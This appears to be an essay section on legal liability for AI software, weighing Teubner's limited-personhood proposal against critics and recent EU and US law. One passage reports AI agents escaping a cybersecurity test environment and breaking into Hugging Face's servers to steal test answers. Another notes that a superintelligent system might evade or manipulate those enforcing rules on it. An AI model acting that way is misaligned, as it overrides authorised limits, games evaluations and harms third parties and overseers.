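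Auer then asks why decision under uncertainty should be the threshold. In her view it only describes a technical risk, like those in road traffic or in planning a building. She takes autonomy in private law to mean the ability to arrange one's own affairs responsibly by legal means, and she does not think a program acquires it by becoming harder to predict. She accuses Teubner of mixing this low threshold with overtones of moral autonomy such as a "digital conscience". That is unfair, because he mentions a digital conscience only to say that he does not require one. He can also reply that a building fails his first condition because it does not choose between alternatives. But her criticism still applies to his third condition. A programmer's inability to foresee a choice may explain why no human was at fault, but it does not explain why the software should have legal capacity.

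Auer next argues that liability rules do not need a new legal status. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and being liable does not make it a legal person. She thinks courts can deal with software by setting stricter standards of care for its programmers and users, and by shifting the burden of proof according to who controls the risk. She applies similar reasoning to contracts. Teubner compares software to a human representative, but a representative must make its own declaration of intent, and she objects that he infers software's ability to do so from the comparison itself. She likens this circular reasoning to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

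Teubner answers that German courts judge declarations by how others may understand them. This removes the need for awareness, but it does not show that the declaration is the software's rather than the operator's. Chopra and White explain many of the same contracts by treating the software's output as a sign of the operator's intention. So Auer seems right that the new status is not strictly necessary. It may still be convenient, especially since she admits that lawyers have yet to work out the detailed rules she prefers.

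Auer is less persuasive about deterrence. She argues that the rules on representation exist to manage a conflict of interest between principal and agent. A human representative has a reason to stay within her authority because she may have to pay if she exceeds it. Software does not respond to such threats, and it would be simpler to program it to stay within its authority. Programming works for a fixed limit, such as the $800 minimum for the laptop, but less well for the quality of an investment decision, which nobody can fully specify in advance. More importantly, it is always the principal who pays under Teubner's proposal, and the principal can respond by choosing better software, restricting what it does or not using it at all.

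Finally, Auer denies that an uncompensated loss is necessarily a problem. Damages are the exception in private law, and most losses stay with the person who suffers them because they result from chance, not from a breach of duty. Otherwise people would have to be excessively careful. She is right that a responsibility gap does not by itself show that anyone should pay. But Teubner points out that a bank would be liable under § 278 if an employee made the same error. Auer replies that equal treatment is irrelevant, because a software helper cannot be deterred by the prospect of reimbursing its principal. This reply fails because § 278 also protects the client, and makes the bank liable whether or not it recovers anything from the employee. It is also unclear why a wrong decision should count as chance only when software makes it.

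Teubner's argument that the principal should pay therefore still holds, but his argument that the software must first have a legal status fails. Auer agrees with him that a special strict liability rule is not needed at present, but her reason is that the technology is still too unsettled for legislation of either kind.

### Novelli's functional case

Claudio Novelli, an Italian legal scholar, gives software a legal status for similar reasons but differs on who pays. In *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context* (2022), he takes a functional approach, basing legal status on what that status does for a legal system rather than on the entity's mind or moral worth. On this view, a person is just a point to which lawmakers can attach rights and duties, and the question is whether adding one brings practical benefits.

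Novelli thinks it might when an AI system causes harm that nobody could have foreseen and negligence rules leave a responsibility gap. Strict liability would close the gap, but it could discourage manufacturers from producing AI or customers from buying it, depending on who pays. He would therefore give some AI systems their own assets, paid for by the people who develop, supply and use them. A public register would state how much money each system had, and a certificate would describe its technical features. The systems could also earn and invest money or buy insurance. Victims would claim against these assets, while negligent people would remain liable under the ordinary rules.

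Novelli borrows Chopra and White's distinction and proposes only dependent personhood. He also limits it to systems that are both unpredictable and capable of serious social harm, so a highly autonomous but harmless robot would still be a tool. He admits that victims could find it difficult to show that a failure came entirely from the machine, and that a simpler no-fault scheme might be enough if such failures are rare. He also finds it a "fairly well-founded" worry that manufacturers would have less reason to improve safety if others shared the cost, although he points out that car makers still compete on safety and must meet legal standards.

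Teubner's proposal is a minority view. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021) report in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* that most jurists would prefer to adapt existing liability rules, though they doubt this will be enough as AI becomes more autonomous.

Novelli and Teubner both use legal status to deal with unpredictable decisions, and neither requires consciousness. But Teubner makes the principal pay for an actant's wrongs, whereas Novelli makes the AI pay from a limited fund. Auer's doubts about deterrence are more damaging to Novelli's scheme, because it weakens the incentives of the people who could prevent the harm. It could also leave victims worse off. If an AI with $1 million caused a loss of $20 million, the victim would have to persuade a court to hold the AI's funders liable for the rest, as courts occasionally do with a company's shareholders.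 Novelli thinks this would be possible, and that regulators could bar an AI from transactions its assets do not cover. Under Teubner's scheme, the victim could claim the whole $20 million directly from the principal.

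## Do the objections of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant defeat his proposal?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", which would pay for the damage they caused. The request was not binding, and the Parliament listed this status as only one option to examine. But the request alarmed the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argued against legal personhood for machines in a paper published later that year. They feared that robots would have rights against people, while people would have no practical way to enforce the robots' duties.

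Like Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, Teubner does not want electronic persons, at least for software that works for someone else. Beckers and Teubner think full personhood would make sense only for a program that pursued its own interests. They add that when many programs interact, a victim could never identify which electronic person was responsible. The three critics were therefore attacking a different proposal, and it is unclear how much of their case applies to his.

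### What the critics and Teubner agree on

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant begin with the idea that legal personhood is a fiction, meaning that a thing is a legal person because a legal system decides to treat it as one. In 1930, for instance, a group of states set up the Bank for International Settlements by treaty and made it a person under international law, although it was a company with shareholders and some of those involved doubted that this was possible. Nothing in the nature of a robot prevents a legal system from treating it as a person too.

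Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also hold that personhood is divisible, since a legal system can grant some rights and duties without the rest. The United Nations can bring a claim against a state, but it does not have all the rights of a state. Teubner accepts both points, although he thinks people usually treat something as an actor before the law does. The limited legal personhood he proposes depends on personhood being divisible.

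Their remaining premise is that legal rights and duties may be worthless in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, which cannot go to court. Those rights have some effect because the constitution also lets anyone in the country sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 two residents did so and stopped a road-widening scheme that was damaging a watershed. Duties can also be hard to enforce. The United Nations has been a recognised legal person since the late 1940s, but there is still no reliable procedure for suing it. This premise does little to weaken Teubner's proposal, because his actant has no rights to defend or debts to pay.

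Bryson, Diamantis and Grant conclude that purely synthetic entities should never become legal persons. This is hard to reconcile with their view that personhood is divisible, which implies that each right or power should be assessed separately. They acknowledge that a full treatment would do this, and say that their main aim is to raise a warning. They never ask whether software should be able to bind a principal to a contract, or whether its error should count as a breach of the principal's duty. Their argument may well defeat the case for electronic personhood, but it does not support a ban on every lesser status.

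Their moral argument does not affect Teubner's proposal much either. They say that nobody agrees on what gives a being moral rights, that no current robot clearly qualifies, and that engineers are free not to build one that would. They add that even a robot with moral rights would not automatically deserve legal personhood, because lawmakers would first have to check for conflicts with the rights of people. Teubner can accept all of this, because he wants limited legal personhood for software in order to benefit the people who deal with it. The critics also say that a legal system should serve the interests of those it already recognises. Limited legal personhood passes that test if it helps the victims of software errors more than it harms anyone else.

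### Liability shields

The critics' strongest objection is that people would use robots to avoid paying for harm. Someone planning a risky activity could have a robot carry it out, and the victims would then have to sue a robot with no money.

They illustrate this with the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily, and when the price of tin collapsed, it could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states in the English courts. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected the claims because the creditors had contracted with the Council and no rule made its members liable for its debts. The creditors could only hope that the states would pay voluntarily.

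Courts can disregard a company's separate personality and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do. The Tin Council's creditors failed partly because the organisation was a new kind of legal person without precedents. The critics expect electronic persons to cause similar trouble. They also point out that a company has people behind it, whereas an advanced robot might have nobody directing it. Lawmakers could require the robot's creator to give it money at the start, but the robot might spend that money, and it could not go to prison.

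Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, makes a similar point about incentives. He argues that even if an electronic person filled a real gap in liability, it would also take over responsibility that existing people and companies now bear, giving them a reason to transfer more of their risks to it. He also thinks such gaps are "often overstated".

### When the user is the principal

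Under Beckers and Teubner's first regime, the user is liable for an actant's wrongful decision. The actant owes nothing, so the user gains nothing by trying to shift liability to it. In this respect Teubner's proposal is the opposite of electronic personhood, because it makes a human or a company liable for decisions that might otherwise be nobody's responsibility.

The user may still be unable to pay. Suppose traders set up a company with $50,000 and let a program manage a client's money. The program breaches the company's duty and the client loses $5 million. The client has a good claim but will recover very little, much like the Tin Council's creditors. However, the company protects the traders here, not the program's legal status, and the result would be the same if a careless employee had managed the money. Compulsory insurance or minimum capital would help in both cases. Beckers and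 Teubner include neither in their rules for this regime, which is a weakness, although lawmakers could easily add them.

The user's sole liability is a more serious problem. The regime applies only if no programmer could have foreseen or explained the decision, so a producer who sells an opaque program owes nothing under it. Beckers and Teubner leave the producer's share of the risk to product liability, which they say has considerable gaps.

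Their division of risk is reasonable when a bank commissions a trading system, since the bank can inspect the system and negotiate a promise of compensation from the producer. It is less fair to a small firm that buys a program off the shelf and cannot examine or improve it. The producer can do both, but has less reason to make the program's decisions explainable. The effect is similar to that of the shield the critics had in mind, though not quite the same. Allowing the user to recover part of the damages from the producer would reduce the problem. Beckers and Teubner provide such a right between the members of a hybrid, but not here.

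### Who answers for hybrids and risk pools?

For hybrids, Beckers and Teubner avoid the Tin Council problem by making the members liable for the group's decisions. The creditors in the Tin Council case lost because no such rule existed. Beckers and Teubner model this rule on American enterprise liability and *Gesamthandshaftung*, a German form of liability for people who hold property jointly.

The objection returns in the most ambitious part of Teubner's theory, where he and Beckers consider making the hybrid a full legal subject in the future. They say liability has to pass to the members as long as the hybrid has no assets of its own. If it did have assets, lawmakers would need to decide whether the members remained liable once the money ran out. If they did not, a news organisation could form a hybrid with its software, leave it almost no money, and let it make the risky accusations.

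The producer can also be hard to identify. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, mentions AI models that someone other than the original developer has retrained or merged with another model. Beckers and Teubner treat the producer as the centre of the network, which works better for a commercial product than for a model that several strangers have altered.

Risk pools do not involve personhood, so nobody can use a robot's legal status to avoid liability. But contributions to the fund depend mainly on market share. A firm with a reckless trading program would pay the same as a careful competitor of the same size, and others would bear most of the cost of its recklessness. The regulator could partly address this by making firms repair the damage and, in extreme cases, shutting a system down. The fund must also be able to collect money from everyone who creates the risk. An exchange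 can charge for access, but it is less clear who would collect the fee from programs interacting on the open internet.

### Diamantis's later work

Diamantis later developed his own theory of who should pay for harm by algorithms, and it is surprisingly close to Teubner's first regime. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he argues that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the company should be liable as it would be for a human employee. In a blog post (2020), Diamantis justifies the two conditions by arguing that it would be unfair to charge a company that never sought to benefit from the algorithm, and pointless to charge one that had too little control to fix it.

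Teubner and Diamantis both compare software to an employee and hold someone else liable for its errors. Diamantis does this without giving the algorithm any legal status, by treating its conduct as the company's own. His theory therefore supports the conclusion, which Auer's criticism already suggested, that vicarious liability does not require a new legal person. It also covers crimes, which Teubner's regimes do not.

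Teubner and Diamantis differ on which company pays. Teubner would hold the user who delegated the task liable, while Diamantis would choose the company that controls the program and benefits from it, which may be the developer. Diamantis's test deals better with a small firm that bought an opaque program, since the developer may still control the program through updates and earn a fee each time it runs. In the K1 dispute, the three critics' view would require Li to prove that Tyndaris or 42.cx had breached a duty of its own. Diamantis's later test would probably make Tyndaris pay for any wrongful decision by K1, because Tyndaris ran the account and charged for doing so.

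Vicarious liability also requires a way to decide when software has acted wrongfully, which Beckers and Teubner leave largely to the existing rules of contract and tort. Diamantis, in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a statistical test. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. A self-driving car, for example, would be negligent if it caused more accidents per mile than the average for all cars, and the standard would rise as the technology improved. This works well for road accidents, which are easy to count. It would be less useful for a trading system, because losing money is a normal part of investing. The test also measures the algorithm's overall record, while a client usually wants to know whether one particular decision was wrong.

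Diamantis does not think the problem is solved. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he sets out criteria that any model should meet, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and encouragement for explainable programs, and he finds that most available models fail them. Beckers and Teubner list him among the writers who apply vicarious liability to every kind of algorithmic harm. They reject this approach because it does not work for hybrids and risk pools, where nobody can identify the algorithm that went wrong.

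### Software with nobody behind it

The critics' concern about robots that nobody directs seemed speculative in 2017, but it has become more practical as AI systems have started to carry out long tasks alone. In July 2026, according to Pearson, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so it was obvious whom Hugging Face could sue. It would be much less obvious if the owner had disappeared, or if someone had deliberately released an agent to act alone.

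The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan builds her argument around this difference. Her 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, distinguishes three cases: one firm builds and runs the agent, the developer and the operator are separate but known, or neither can be identified. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against each case. All five fail when nobody can be identified, because each needs someone to hold responsible.

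Rajagopalan argues that personhood would not help. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom courts could find, question and replace. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers all act this way. An AI agent with no known operator has no such officeholder, and calling it a legal person would provide neither an officeholder nor money. She would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. Agents would have to be registered, have financial backing and identify themselves when they act, and authorities could trace and suspend them. According to Pearson, Rajagopalan compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality, which lawful businesses could refuse to serve.

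This exposes a limit of Teubner's first regime, which begins with a principal who delegates a task. If nobody can find the principal, limited legal personhood does not help the victim. A risk pool could compensate some victims, but only if lawmakers had set one up and found someone to finance it. In ordinary cases, however, Rajagopalan's proposal does not compete with Teubner's. Registration would help a victim find the user, but a court would still need a rule for when the user must pay for the program's decision.

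Others want to give AI more legal status for the same reason. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that a ban could make it harder to hold anyone liable when no human was at fault, and that an AI with goals of its own might respond to legal rewards and penalties. Argentina's government made a similar proposal in a bill it sent to Congress on 29 May 2026, which would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its own assets for harm its agents caused. The American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein discuss the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

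Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support the general idea but think the bill omits necessary safeguards. They would require a public register, disclosure of the human owners, and a digital key linking each agent to its company. Without these, a victim could not tell which company to sue. The safeguards would make the company easier to find but would not ensure that it had enough money to pay the claim, so the Tin Council objection still applies. Chesterman adds that a fine deters an AI system only if it is programmed to seek economic gain. Teubner avoids both difficulties by directing the claim at the principal.

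Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, considers whether superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in almost every field, would change the case for AI personhood. Licences, liability and penalties work only if a state can enforce them, and a superintelligent system might evade or manipulate the people trying to do so. He does not think personhood would solve this, because such a "person" might have no assets to lose and no conscience. He thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but none has to and all should refrain for now. Unlike Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, he would reconsider if a system showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability.

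Chesterman lists "agency status" without personhood as one option for the meantime. In limited settings such as automated trading, software could act on behalf of people but never in its own name, and those people would remain liable. This is almost exactly Teubner's actant. A prominent sceptic of AI personhood can therefore consider the substance of Teubner's first regime while rejecting the label, as Chopra and White did.

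### What lawmakers have done

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly moved away from personhood. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that AI is legally an object wherever the law has settled the question. Pearson notes that the European Commission shelved the idea of electronic persons. The European Parliament itself said in an October 2020 resolution that AI systems did not need legal personality.

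In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove that a human or a company was at fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software, including AI, counts as a product, so its manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the defect, a court can presume one once the victim shows that it is likely. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of private data, not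 for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy.

In the United States, Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022 and Utah followed in 2024. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* quotes an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood". That wording would probably exclude Teubner's limited version too, but it would not prevent a legislature from making users liable for their software's errors, as Diamantis proposes. *The Phantom Agent*, a recent article on AI and legal responsibility, goes further, concluding that existing rules on agency and attribution already serve the practical purposes of personhood.

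The responsibility gap has therefore narrowed since Teubner described it in 2018, but mainly for physical harm. If defective software in a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the new directive gives the pedestrian a claim against the manufacturer. An investor who loses money, or a person whom a program falsely accuses of a crime, gains nothing from the directive and must usually still show that a human or a company breached a duty. Teubner emphasised these harms, and the withdrawn proposal might have made some of them easier to prove. Chesterman's remark that the gaps are overstated is more convincing for accidents than for financial loss. Lawmakers may have left out financial loss deliberately, in line with Auer's view of uncompensated losses, but that would not answer Teubner's argument about equal treatment under § 278.
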